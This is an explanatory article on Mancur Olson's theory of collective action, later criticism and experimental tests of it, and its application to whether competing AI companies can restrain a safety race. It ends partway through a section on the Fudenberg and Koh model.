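# Olson's logic of collective action and the coordination problem in AI

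## What did Olson argue about groups and shared goods?

The theory of collective action is about when people who share an interest will act together to further it. Its founding text is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson. Social scientists have since used the theory to study trade unions, cartels, lobbies and military alliances. Writers on AI now use it to ask whether rival companies or governments could agree to slow down.

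Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what they want and how to get it. When his book came out, most scholars assumed that a group with a common interest would try to further it. Marxists expected workers to act as a class because the class would gain, and American political scientists such as Arthur Bentley and David Truman expected a group to organize once something threatened its interests. These scholars' assumption seemed to follow from the premise that people pursue their own interests, since everyone in the group would gain from reaching the shared goal. Olson replied that it does not follow, and that for large groups the premise implies the opposite.

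### Collective goods and free riding

Olson's argument is about groups that try to get a collective good, also called a public good. He defined this as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. National defence is the standard example, because an army that protects one household also protects its neighbours, whether or not they have paid. Enjoying such a good without paying toward it is called free riding.

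A good is collective only for a particular group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. A tariff is a collective good for the industry that supports it and a cost to everyone who buys the product.

Economists had long used this idea to explain why states need taxes. *Models of Collective Action*, a later review of the field, describes Olson as extending it from goods such as armies, parks and sewers to every group goal. For example, when a union wins a higher wage, all the workers it covers get the raise, including those who never paid dues. Olson used the state to test whether loyalty could make up for the missing incentive. States can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common language, and they supply the law and order that every economy needs, yet no major state in modern history has funded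 itself through voluntary contributions.

Olson then compared the members of a lobby with firms in a competitive market. Wheat farmers would all gain from a higher price, but each also gains by selling more as long as the price exceeds the cost of growing one more bushel. So they all expand, the price falls, and they can end up with less revenue than before. A farmer who foresaw this and held back would do worse still, because the price would fall just as far and he would have less to sell. If the same farmers want the government to prop up the price, someone has to pay for organizers and publicity. One farmer's dues will not decide the outcome, and he will get any higher price whether or not he pays, so he keeps his money for the same reason that he kept planting.

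Nobody in a large organization notices one missing subscription, so a farmer need not fear that others will quit if he does. Olson pointed out that if this fear were enough to keep farmers paying, prices in a competitive market would never fall either, since each firm would foresee that its own expansion would set off everyone else's. Firms expand anyway because nobody in a large market notices one firm's extra output.

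He also claimed that his argument does not depend on people being selfish. A farmer who cared only about other farmers would still not cut his crop to raise the price, because nobody would notice the effect. It would be like trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This is one of the weaker steps in the book, because a price rise too small for any one farmer to notice can still add up to a meaningful sum across a million farmers. Where demand responds little to price, that sum exceeds the revenue the altruistic farmer gives up.

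### The model

The algebra in the first chapter settles when one member would supply the good alone. Let $T$ be the amount of the good that the group obtains. Let $S_g$ be the "size" of the group, which reflects both how many members it has and how much a unit of the good is worth to each. The gain to the whole group is then

$$V_g = S_g \times T.$$

Olson gives the example of a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate, where $S_g$ is the total assessed value of their property and $T$ is the rebate per dollar of assessed value.

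One member, $i$, receives a gain $V_i$, which is a fraction $F_i = V_i/V_g$ of the total. The cost of the good, $C$, rises with $T$. A member who pays for everything therefore comes out ahead by $V_i - C$, and she does best where the last unit brings her exactly what it costs:

$$F_i \frac{dV_g}{dT} = \frac{dC}{dT}.$$

The term $dV_g/dT$ is the group's gain from a little more of the good, and $dC/dT$ is the added cost. A member deciding whether to provide more counts only her own fraction of the gain, but she pays the whole cost.

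That equation gives the amount she would buy if she bought any. Whether she buys at all depends on totals. Her gain must exceed the cost, $V_i > C$, and dividing both sides by $V_g$ gives

$$F_i > \frac{C}{V_g}.$$

A group member will pay for a shared good alone only if her share of the group's benefit is larger than the cost divided by that benefit. Suppose a rebate would save a town's property owners a million dollars and the campaign for it costs 60,000, or 6 percent of the benefit. An owner with a tenth of the taxable property would save 100,000 dollars and will fund the campaign himself, while an owner with a thousandth would save 1,000 and will not.

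The best amount for the group is the one at which $dV_g/dT = dC/dT$, with no $F_i$ in the equation. Any individual buys less than that. Separate purchases don't add up to the group's best amount, even though the fractions add up to one, because whatever one member buys goes to everybody. Once the member with the largest fraction has bought her preferred amount, the others already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they buy nothing.

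Olson found that voluntary contributions reach the best level for the group only if members split the cost of each additional unit of the shared good in exactly the same proportions as its benefit. For example, a sharecropper who pays for all the fertilizer but keeps only part of the crop buys too little fertilizer.

### Five people and a prisoner's dilemma

For example, five people can each give one unit of a collective good or give nothing. For each unit given, the giver loses 8 and each of the five people, including the giver, gains 5. The table shows one person's net benefit, depending on how many of the others give.

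| Others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This person gives nothing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| This person gives one unit | −3 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |

Giving leaves a person 3 worse off in every column, so nobody gives and everybody gets 0. If all five had given, each would have netted 17, for a group total of 85. In the model's terms, each member's fraction is 1/5, or 0.20, but a unit costs 8/25, or 0.32, of its value to the group, so nobody meets the condition for giving alone.

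The problem Olson describes is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Hardin (1971) put Olson's argument in this form in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes its strategic structure the same way.

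Now suppose one of the five values each unit at 9 instead of 5. She gains 1 by giving, whatever the others do, so she gives. The other four would still lose 3 each by giving, so they don't, but they each get 5 from her unit. Each unit is now worth 29 to the group and costs 8, so the group gains 21 from hers, where before it gained nothing. That is a fifth of the 105 it would gain if all five gave.

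She also pays the entire cost but gets less than a third of the benefit, and she ends up with 1 while each free rider has 5. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He put the word in quotation marks because he meant no moral judgment, and he suggested that the pattern might explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the burden in alliances such as NATO. In a footnote he conceded that the simple model exaggerates the pattern, because paying leaves the large member poorer and free riding leaves the small ones richer, which shifts some of the demand for the good toward the small members.

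Olson thought a large member's threat to cut back would do little to win help from the others, since the large member would suffer most from the cut. But he left out the money she would save. In this example, withholding her unit would lose her a net gain of only 1, while each of the others would lose 5. She would still have difficulty bargaining, because the others know she prefers giving to not giving.

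### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by what their members have reason to do. In a *privileged* group, at least one member, like the woman who values the good at 9, gains enough to provide it even if no one else contributes. He wrote only of a "presumption" that such a group gets its good, since several members who would each gain enough to provide it alone might wait for one another.

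In an *intermediate* group, no member would provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether each of them contributes. If one stops, the others notice their burden rise and may stop as well. A member who foresees this may keep contributing. "He might; or he might not," Olson wrote. He called the outcome indeterminate and doubted that the game theory of his day could settle it in general. The group cannot obtain the good without at least some tacit coordination.

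A *latent* group is so large that one member's contribution makes no perceptible difference to any other member. The others don't react when a member fails to contribute, so no member has a reason to contribute. Olson stated categorically that such a group will not get its shared good without coercion or some outside inducement.

The five identical people in the table form an intermediate group, because each unit given changes everyone's payoff by 5. In the table nobody gives, but only because each person chooses once and independently. If they meet repeatedly and can respond to what the others do, they might give. Readers overstate Olson's claim when they take him to predict failure wherever no single party would provide the good alone.

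A group's size alone does not determine its class. Groups with very unequal members do better than equal groups of the same size, and so do groups whose good costs little relative to its value. Olson defined noticeability by what members know under existing arrangements, so an organization that publishes who has paid can make contributions noticeable. He knew of no group that had gone much beyond improving information in this way.

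Group size is the main factor in Olson's account. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, so each would buy less of the shared good. A handful of members are also less likely to gain enough to strike a deal among themselves, and finding, persuading and coordinating people costs more in total. Olson therefore concluded, in his most quoted line, that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." Later writers call this the group-size paradox, and critics have narrowed the conditions under which it holds.

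Olson's evidence that small groups act more readily than large ones was suggestive at best. He cited the sociologist John James, who found that in a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But James had not set out to test this theory, and a bank might keep its working committees small to save time. Olson's argument fits shareholders more closely. Thousands of small owners can legally dismiss bad managers but rarely do, because almost all the gain from one owner's effort would go to the others.

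One friendly critic suggested that a large group's existing organization could ask members to sign pledges and warn them that it would stop providing the good unless nearly everyone signed. Olson thought this would fail. If a few members could refuse, each would expect to be one of them. If everyone had to sign, each member could block the arrangement and would demand a bribe for signing.

### Rivals, newcomers and holdouts

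The same bargaining problem arises among firms that try to limit competition with each other, and it led Olson to distinguish two kinds of collective good. An *inclusive* good provides more benefit as more people share it. A lobby for lower taxes seeks an inclusive good, so it welcomes recruits, who help with the cost and take little or nothing from existing members. The benefit of an *exclusive* good is fixed. A high market price is exclusive because customers will buy only so much at that price, so each firm's sales leave less for the others. Firms that share an exclusive good therefore want as few others in the group as possible.

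Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive depends on its goal, not its membership. The firms in one industry are an exclusive group when they cut output to raise prices and an inclusive group when they ask for a tariff. Labour unions are both at once, and Olson thought this explained why they preach working-class solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to keep workers out.

A sufficiently large firm may limit its output without any agreement with other firms. Olson applied his model to an industry with negligible production costs and reached the same result as the French economist Cournot had in the nineteenth century. If a firm with a quarter of the market cuts its output by 4 percent, the industry's output falls by 1 percent. The firm breaks even if this raises the price by 4 percent, and profits if the price rises more. With a thousand equal firms, a 1 percent cut in the industry's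 output would have to raise the price by 1,000 percent before any firm would cut its output.

When no firm is large enough to restrict output on its own, the firms need an agreement. Each firm would like its rivals to leave the market, but it usually needs all those that remain to take part. Suppose nine firms out of ten cut output to support a price. The tenth can expand and sell at that price, and each unit it adds displaces one of theirs. If the nine keep defending the price, they will eventually sell nothing. Only steeply rising costs at the tenth firm would limit their losses, and even then it would gain more than the firms that kept the agreement.

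Because a single refusal can wreck the agreement, a holdout has great bargaining power and can ask for most of the gains in return for joining. Every other firm can do the same, so the bargaining grows fierce and agreement becomes less likely. Olson compared the effect to a constitution that requires unanimous votes. An inclusive group rarely has this trouble. Someone who refuses to help a tax lobby, for example, takes nothing away from those who do, and they can go ahead without him.

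### How large groups organize anyway

Olson used *selective incentives* to explain why some very large groups do organize, such as the American workers, doctors and farmers who had powerful lobbies in 1965. A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that reaches only those who contribute, or only those who do not. To work, it must be worth more to the individual than his share of the cost. It can be coercive, as when a state threatens to punish people who don't pay taxes. Social pressure is also a selective incentive, since people can shun a shirker and honour a volunteer, but it works mainly among people who know each other. A large group can use it by dividing into a federation of small ones.

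Olson developed his *by-product theory* of large lobbies from this. An organization that only lobbies has no benefits it can withhold from nonmembers. Large lobbies therefore grow out of organizations that exist for another purpose and can use it to compel or attract members. Unions could make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association offered doctors help against malpractice suits and a journal that 89 percent of doctors in a Michigan survey received.

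The Farm Bureau is Olson's best case, because changes in its membership help to show whether farmers joined for its lobbying or for benefits reserved for members. From 1914 the federal government helped to pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods, and many states funded an agent only where farmers had formed a local association. These associations became the Farm Bureau. Members got technical publications and priority for the agent's time, and by 1921 there were 466,000 of them. Then an agreement restricted the help that agents could give the Bureau. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the Bureau was winning popular farm legislation. It began to recover when New Deal subsidies started to pass through the county agents. Growth sped up as state bureaus copied a scheme from Illinois, where Bureau-owned insurance companies and cooperatives kept their best terms for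 members. By 1947 the Bureau had 1,275,000 members. Olson noted that it had grown fastest when polls and elections suggested its policies were least popular.

The National Farmers Organization was trying to raise prices by persuading farmers to keep produce off the market, but had so far failed. Olson wrote that if it succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute his theory.

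Olson explained business lobbies differently, with what he called the *special-interest theory*. Of 1,247 organizations in an index of Washington lobbies, 825 represented business. Olson attributed this to the fact that most industries have few firms, which makes these industries privileged or intermediate groups that can organize without selective incentives. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole lacks this advantage because all firms together form a latent group. About 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied roughly half its money. Business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws, even though single industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes.

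Olson admitted that his theory explains little about charities, religious bodies or people who work for lost causes. In a footnote on utopian movements, he also suggested that if members believe the benefit is infinite or too large to calculate, even a tiny share of it or a tiny increase in its probability could outweigh what they give up by helping. A very large group could then behave like a privileged one.

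In a 1971 appendix, Olson considered the suggestion that leaders might organize groups for their own gain. Such a "political entrepreneur" can speed up bargaining in a small group, but bargaining won't work in a latent group, so the entrepreneur has to invent a selective incentive.

Many groups never find a selective incentive. Olson ended the book with these "forgotten groups": migrant farm workers, taxpayers, consumers, and the multitudes who want peace or stable prices. He observed that people could halt an inflation by all spending less, but that nobody expects them to do it voluntarily. In the appendix he granted that politicians seeking votes may still look after people who have no lobby. In *collective action*, an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Olson (2008) added that selective incentives are harder to find lower down the social scale. Doctors and lawyers usually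 organize before labour unions appear, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. The unemployed have no workplace to picket, and they cannot make membership a condition of a job.

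## Which parts of the theory have survived criticism and experiment?

Olson's claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests can mean that a larger group is less likely to get any of the shared good, that it gets a smaller total amount, or that it falls further short of the amount that would be best for its members. Later work has refuted the claim about total amounts for goods that newcomers can enjoy without leaving less for others. The claim about the shortfall has held up much better. Whether a larger group is less likely to get any of the good depends on what the good costs and how unequal the members are.

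### How much a larger group provides

In 1974 the political scientist John Chamberlin showed that a larger group can get more of a shared good even though each member gives less. His result applies to pure public goods, which an extra person can use without leaving less for others.

Suppose each member of a group has 100 dollars to divide between private spending and a shared good, and wants to maximize her private spending multiplied by the group's total spending on the good. Alone, she would spend 50 dollars on each. When others contribute, she cuts her own gift by only 50 cents for each dollar they give, because their gifts act like extra income and she wants to put part of it into the shared good. In a group of $n$ such people, each gives $100/(n+1)$ dollars. The group would do best if everyone gave half, for a total of $50n$ dollars.

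| Members | Each gives | Total given | Best total | Share of best total reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 450 | 20% |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4,950 | 2% |

The total rises with every new member, yet the group falls further and further behind its own best.

As a group grows, its total contributions rise only if members cut back by less than a dollar for each dollar that others give. In Olson's own model, which subtracts the cost of the good from its benefit, they cut back dollar for dollar, so the total stays the same however many people join. Each member's fraction of the benefit shrinks, as he argued, but if newcomers take nothing from existing members, the group's benefit grows just as fast, so one more unit of the good is worth as much to a member as before.

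Olson's reasoning does work for goods that get crowded. Suppose crowding in the same example divides what each person enjoys by the square root of the number of members. One person alone then enjoys 50, each member of a group of four enjoys 40, and each member of a group of 99 enjoys about 10. Milder crowding delays the decline, but the amount each person enjoys still falls towards zero as the group grows.

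### Whether anyone acts at all

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Oliver and Marwell argued that the effect of group size depends on whether the good costs more when more people share it. They give the example of professors who buy computer terminals that anyone in their department may use. A buyer in a department of 100 gets a tenth of the extra computer time that she would get in a department of 10, so she has much less reason to buy. Olson is right about such goods, but Oliver and Marwell think there are few of them, because people can usually be kept from using a good that costs more for each additional user.

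Lobbying for a tax break costs about the same whether one company benefits or a thousand do. For goods like this, a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing to pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred is keen and rich enough to pay to connect a whole site to an international network. About 10 percent of sites with 10 users would get the connection, compared with about 60 percent of sites with 100 users and almost every site with 1,000.

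A larger group may need fewer contributors than a smaller one. Oliver and Marwell imagine a $125 program for which the average user would give $5. If all users are alike, 25 must contribute. If a few would give much more than average, 15 contributors are enough in a group of 100, and 7 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more big givers. Sociologists call such a set of contributors a critical mass.

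These calculations assume that each person would give a fixed amount whatever the others do. If ten people at a site could each pay for the connection, each might wait for another to do it, and the site might do worse than calculated. The big givers also have to find each other. Oliver and Marwell think this is easier than it sounds, because rich people tend to know other rich people and activists go to the same meetings. They agree with Olson that thousands of isolated people almost never achieve anything through tiny separate gifts.

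### When groups compete

Lobbies often have opponents, and Olson's model has none. In 2001 the economists Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that compete for a prize, such as a public budget or a favourable law. Each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort that all the groups make. If group $i$ wins, each of its $N_i$ members receives

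$$w_i = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\frac{M}{N_i}.$$

Here $P$ is a benefit that every member enjoys in full, such as a legal right, and $M$ is a sum that the members divide equally. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how public the prize is.

The result depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. Suppose a member's cost of making effort $a$ is proportional to $a^{1+\alpha}$. Esteban and Ray prove that a larger group is at least as likely to win whenever the public part makes up at least $1-\alpha$ of the prize's value to a member. For example, if $\alpha$ is one half, it is enough for half of that value to be public.

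When $\alpha$ is 1, the cost rises with the square of effort. If the prize is entirely money, each member of a group ten times as large has a tenth as much to win and makes a tenth of the effort. The two groups therefore make the same total effort and have the same chance of winning. If the cost rises more steeply, or if any of the prize is public, the larger group is more likely to win.

Costs rise steeply when people contribute time, since each hour given up leaves fewer for everything else. They rise less steeply when a rich lobby can borrow money at a steady rate. Esteban and Ray suggest that this difference is why battles over welfare programmes involve broad coalitions while narrow groups seek tariffs, but they did not test the idea. They also show that when the prize is entirely money, each member of a larger group ends up with less, even if the group wins more often.

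Their model assumes that the first bit of effort is almost no burden. In practice, people usually have to learn about an issue before they can act on it, and someone with a tiny stake may not bother. This restores some of the advantage that small groups lose in the model.

### How contributions combine

Olson assumed that contributions add up, as when each factory that cuts its emissions makes the air a little cleaner. Economists now use the term *aggregation technology* for the rule that turns individual contributions into a total supply. Rules other than addition lead to different problems.

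A quarantine is a *weakest-link* good, because the least careful country determines whether a disease spreads. A country that does less than its neighbours lowers its own protection too, so it has no reason to free ride. If all countries are alike, a group of any size can reach its best level of protection. It can also get stuck at a lower level, because no country gains by being more careful than the least careful one. Large groups do worse mainly because they are more likely to include a country that cannot afford to do its part. Richer countries can pay for that country's part, but each would prefer that another did.

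A vaccine is a *best-shot* good, since everyone benefits from the most successful effort and the other efforts add little. A large group is more likely to include a country that can develop one and wants it enough to pay. The countries mainly need to avoid duplicating work or waiting for one another.

Other goods have a *threshold*. Firefighters may achieve little against a wildfire until enough of them arrive. Suppose five people can each give one unit of a good or nothing. Each unit costs 5, split equally among all five people. If they give at least three units in total, each unit brings every person a benefit of 4. If they give fewer than three, nobody gets any benefit. The table shows one person's net benefit.

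| Others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This person gives nothing | 0 | −1 | −2 | 9 | 12 |
| This person gives one unit | −1 | −2 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

If nobody else gives, a person who gives loses 1, so she does better not to give. If everyone else gives, she gets 15 by giving and 12 by not giving. Both outcomes, where everyone gives and where nobody does, are therefore stable. This is an *assurance game*, in which each player wants to cooperate if enough others will. Its players need only be confident that the others will give, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma need a reward or penalty that changes their payoffs. That confidence may still be hard to achieve in a large group of strangers.

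The equal split of costs matters because it makes people who give nothing pay too. Without it, each giver would bear the full cost of 5. Once three others had given, a fourth person would get 11 by giving and 12 by not giving. Three people might still provide the good, but everyone would rather be one of the two who don't give. General giving is therefore stable only if someone can collect the shares. When donors pay separately, a promised refund if the total falls short at least protects them from paying for nothing.

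### Experiments with a hundred people

Most laboratory tests of free riding use groups of about four to ten. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) linked four German laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 people could play at once. In each of ten rounds, every player received 1.20 euros and chose how much to put into a common fund. Each euro in the fund paid every member of the group, including the giver, a set amount that was always less than a euro, so a selfish player would give nothing. After each round, players saw the group's average contribution but not who had given what.

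| Group size | Each member's return per euro | Whole group's return per euro | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | €2.00 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 2 cents | €1.20 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 4 cents | €2.40 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 2 cents | €2.00 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 4 cents | €4.00 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

People in groups of 100 gave substantial amounts to a shared good even though they got back only 2 or 4 cents for each euro they gave. At the same return per member, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60. Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a shared good much as small groups do.

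Large groups did worst when each member's return was barely above $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of members. At exactly $1/N$, the group gets back only what it puts in. Weimann and colleagues think that people give more when the gain from general cooperation is easy to see, and they use the gap between the return and $1/N$ as their measure of how visible that gain is. To test this, they ran eight more versions of the game, bringing the total to 5,160 players. The return was one cent above $1/N$ both in groups of 20 with a return of 6 cents and in groups of 100 with a return of 2 cents, and the two gave similar amounts, 12 and 13 percent.

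The results are less damaging to Olson than this conclusion suggests. Each euro contributed to the fund returned 2 euros to the group as a whole, both in the groups of 8 and in the groups of 100 where each member received 2 cents. Yet the larger groups gave only half as much, and they matched the small groups only when the return was doubled. Contributions in the large groups also fell close to zero by the last round. Players were anonymous and could not talk, so the small groups lacked the social pressure that Olson thought helped such groups act.

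### Ostrom and the governance of commons

In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, the political scientist Ostrom (2000) gave the name "zero contribution thesis" to Olson's claim that self-interested people will not contribute to a collective good. The label leaves out his exceptions for small groups and for groups that use coercion or some other special device. Her evidence mainly challenges his assumptions about what people want.

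In the experiments she reviewed, people typically gave 40 to 60 percent of their money in the first round. Contributions then declined, and over 70 percent of players gave nothing in a final round announced in advance. When experienced players knew that a game would last 40 or 60 rounds instead of 10, their contributions fell more slowly, which suggests that the decline wasn't simply players learning that they earn more by giving nothing. Talking face to face raised contributions through to the last round, even though nobody could enforce a promise.

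Ostrom explains these patterns by supposing that many people are *conditional cooperators*, who give as long as they expect enough others to do the same. Some of them tolerate free riders for longer than others. When the least tolerant give less, they discourage the rest, and contributions keep falling. Other people are *willing punishers*, who will pay to penalize free riders even when they gain nothing.

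In the models Ostrom describes, trustworthy people do well if others can recognize them more reliably than chance. In a large population where nobody can tell who is trustworthy, only the selfish survive. This result supports part of Olson's distinction between small and large groups, though for a different reason than the one Olson gave.

Ostrom also studied how communities manage forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that anyone could overuse. Some have managed them for generations under their own rules. Users often pay guards or take turns watching, so nobody has to punish offenders alone. The penalty for a first offence is often too small to outweigh the gain from cheating, but it shows the offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that the rules still hold. Ostrom drew eight design principles for lasting commons from such cases.

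Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 77 cases. They divided three of the eight principles into two parts each, then checked whether each principle or part was present where management had succeeded and absent where it had failed. The table shows how many cases fit that pattern for each one. The totals differ because many case studies did not mention every principle.

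| Design principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource itself | 29 | 13 |
| Rules of use that suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 20 | 2 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
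| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| Penalties that depend on the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| Cheap local ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 |
| Governments respect the users' right to organize | 35 | 16 |
| Small organizations nested inside larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Two forests in Nepal illustrate why it may matter whom the monitors answer to. In Jylachitti, villagers hired two guards, paid them with contributions from each household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and villagers had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people were starting to take too much timber from the Dhulikhel forest. But the municipality had also banned villagers from gathering even leaf litter and fallen twigs, which may have contributed to the overuse.

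None of this shows that the principles cause success. In one study of 95 Indian villages, forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once their forests were in trouble. Cox and colleagues also report complaints that the boundary rule is too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they go.

Most of the evidence comes from groups that can keep outsiders away from a local resource and whose members can watch one another. Ostrom (2000) acknowledges in *Reformulating the Commons* that even some of these communities fail to prevent overuse. Rapid migration and new technology can break up arrangements that once worked. Larger systems can link small groups together, much as Olson's federations did, but that principle had the weakest support in the review. The guards and fines are also selective incentives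 in Olson's sense. Ostrom's cases show that a community can create such incentives for itself, which Olson's theory largely fails to explain.

### Where Olson's claims hold

Olson's claim that small members exploit large ones is also limited. It holds for a pure public good when members have similar tastes and each takes the others' contributions as given, in which case the richest pay most of the cost. But a large member that can commit first may deliberately give less to make the others give more. A poorer member may also give more because it wants the good more.

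When a commons is overused, the burden can fall on the smaller users. Suppose two firms share a fishery, one with 5 boats and the other with 10. Each boat earns its owner 8 but costs each firm 5 by crowding the water. If all 15 boats go out, the small firm loses 35 while the large one gains 5.

Selective incentives remain a good explanation of why some large groups organize, if members cannot get the same benefit elsewhere. An association that adds the cost of lobbying to the price of its insurance will lose customers to an insurer that does no lobbying. Offering concert tickets to an orchestra's donors works better, because the tickets become more valuable as donations improve the orchestra.

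Olson's claims about group size hold best when contributions add up, people decide independently and sharing a good leaves less for each person. A fixed cost of taking part strengthens these claims. According to Pecorino (2025) in *Group size paradox*, Olson's political conclusion is that concentrated interests are likely to defeat diffuse ones. Members of a concentrated group usually have more at stake, so small numbers alone do not explain such victories. If a tariff costs millions of consumers ten dollars each a year, few of them will spend an evening learning about it, but a producer who gains a million dollars from it has good reason to hire a lobbyist.

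## Can competing AI companies hold each other to restraint?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers at OpenAI, argues that safety is a collective action problem among AI companies. Testing and safeguards take time and money. If being first brings an advantage, a company that cuts back on them gains on its rivals, so the rivals cut back too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

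Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they don't race like this. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. They also acknowledged that later entrants to a market sometimes do better than pioneers, in which case companies have less reason to rush. They expected companies to cooperate more readily when they trust each other, gain a lot from shared caution and lose a lot from shared recklessness. Cooperation is also more likely when a company gains little by cheating and loses little if a rival cheats.

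Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and Olson thought small groups often manage to act together. He never wrote about AI, but his distinction between exclusive and inclusive goods suggests why these companies might still fail. A lead in the market is an exclusive good, because when most companies slow down, one that refuses can take the customers and researchers they give up. A lower risk of catastrophe is an inclusive good, because one company's safety leaves no less for the others. A company that slows down gives up some of its position in the market to lower that risk, but it gets only a tiny fraction of the benefit because everyone alive gains from it.

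### Models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

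When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first and has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, in which every firm would lose 100. With two equal firms, each expects to gain 5, which is a 70 percent chance of safety times an average prize of 50, minus an expected loss of 30 from disaster. With three firms, each expects to lose about 7, so all three would prefer that nobody built it. But since a disaster would hit it anyway, a firm that quits while the others continue expects to lose 30, so each stays in the race. The example keeps the risk fixed, whereas in the actual model adding firms also makes disaster more likely.

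In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers then spend more on safety as well as speed. In larger markets, they make it more dangerous. The model also gives some support to unilateral restraint, because if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too. In Olson's market example, by contrast, the tenth firm expands when the other nine cut their output.

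A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a different result about the number of competitors. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), safety is a weakest-link good because the least careful player determines the risk for everyone. Looser safety restrictions improve a player's odds of winning a prize, so being stricter than the least careful rival lowers those odds without making anyone safer. Everyone therefore relaxes to the same level.

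How far they relax depends on the player who most wants to win. Let $N$ be the number of players and $\pi$ the value of winning to that player, where 1 is the loss that a catastrophe would cause to someone who had not won. Let $\alpha$ measure how strongly a technical edge decides the winner. A given level of restraint can last only if loosening it by 1 percent would cut the chance of survival by at least

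$$\alpha\,\frac{(N-1)\,\pi}{N(N+\pi)}$$

percent. If $\pi$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1, this comes to 0.024 percent for two players and 0.009 percent for ten. Ten players are more careful because a small edge is less likely to decide which of them wins. Two is the most dangerous number whenever $\pi$ is below 1. If a technical edge is decisive enough, players drop all restraint even when they value victory very little.

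So economists disagree on whether a third or fourth company makes the race more dangerous, but in both models the danger comes from having any rival.

Competition can also make companies release products too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a possibly unsafe product now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing now wins market share, but it shows the rival whether such products are safe. That information is an inclusive good, and each firm would like the other to provide it by releasing first.

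The outcome depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. At low risk, both firms may release too early. At higher risk, each may wait for the other to experiment, even when they would earn more in total if both released at once. At very high risk, neither releases, which also maximizes their joint profit. Early release becomes more likely when the first mover gains more and when the two products share the same flaws. Sometimes a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to. In that case, both rushing and both waiting are stable outcomes, as in an assurance game.

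Choi and colleagues also find that a firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefit, so a firm that keeps a quarter of the value it creates should pay for a quarter of the damage. This resembles Olson's rule that members of a group must split costs in the same proportions as benefits. But the model assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which would not be true of an irreversible catastrophe.

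### When rivals might slow down without an agreement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers the most hopeful model. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms care only about profits, and no government intervenes.

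Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced, and safety advances at half their racing speed. If both firms slowed to that speed, their profits would grow by 5 percent a year. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so if it carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 5 percent a year, both firms earn more by slowing down.

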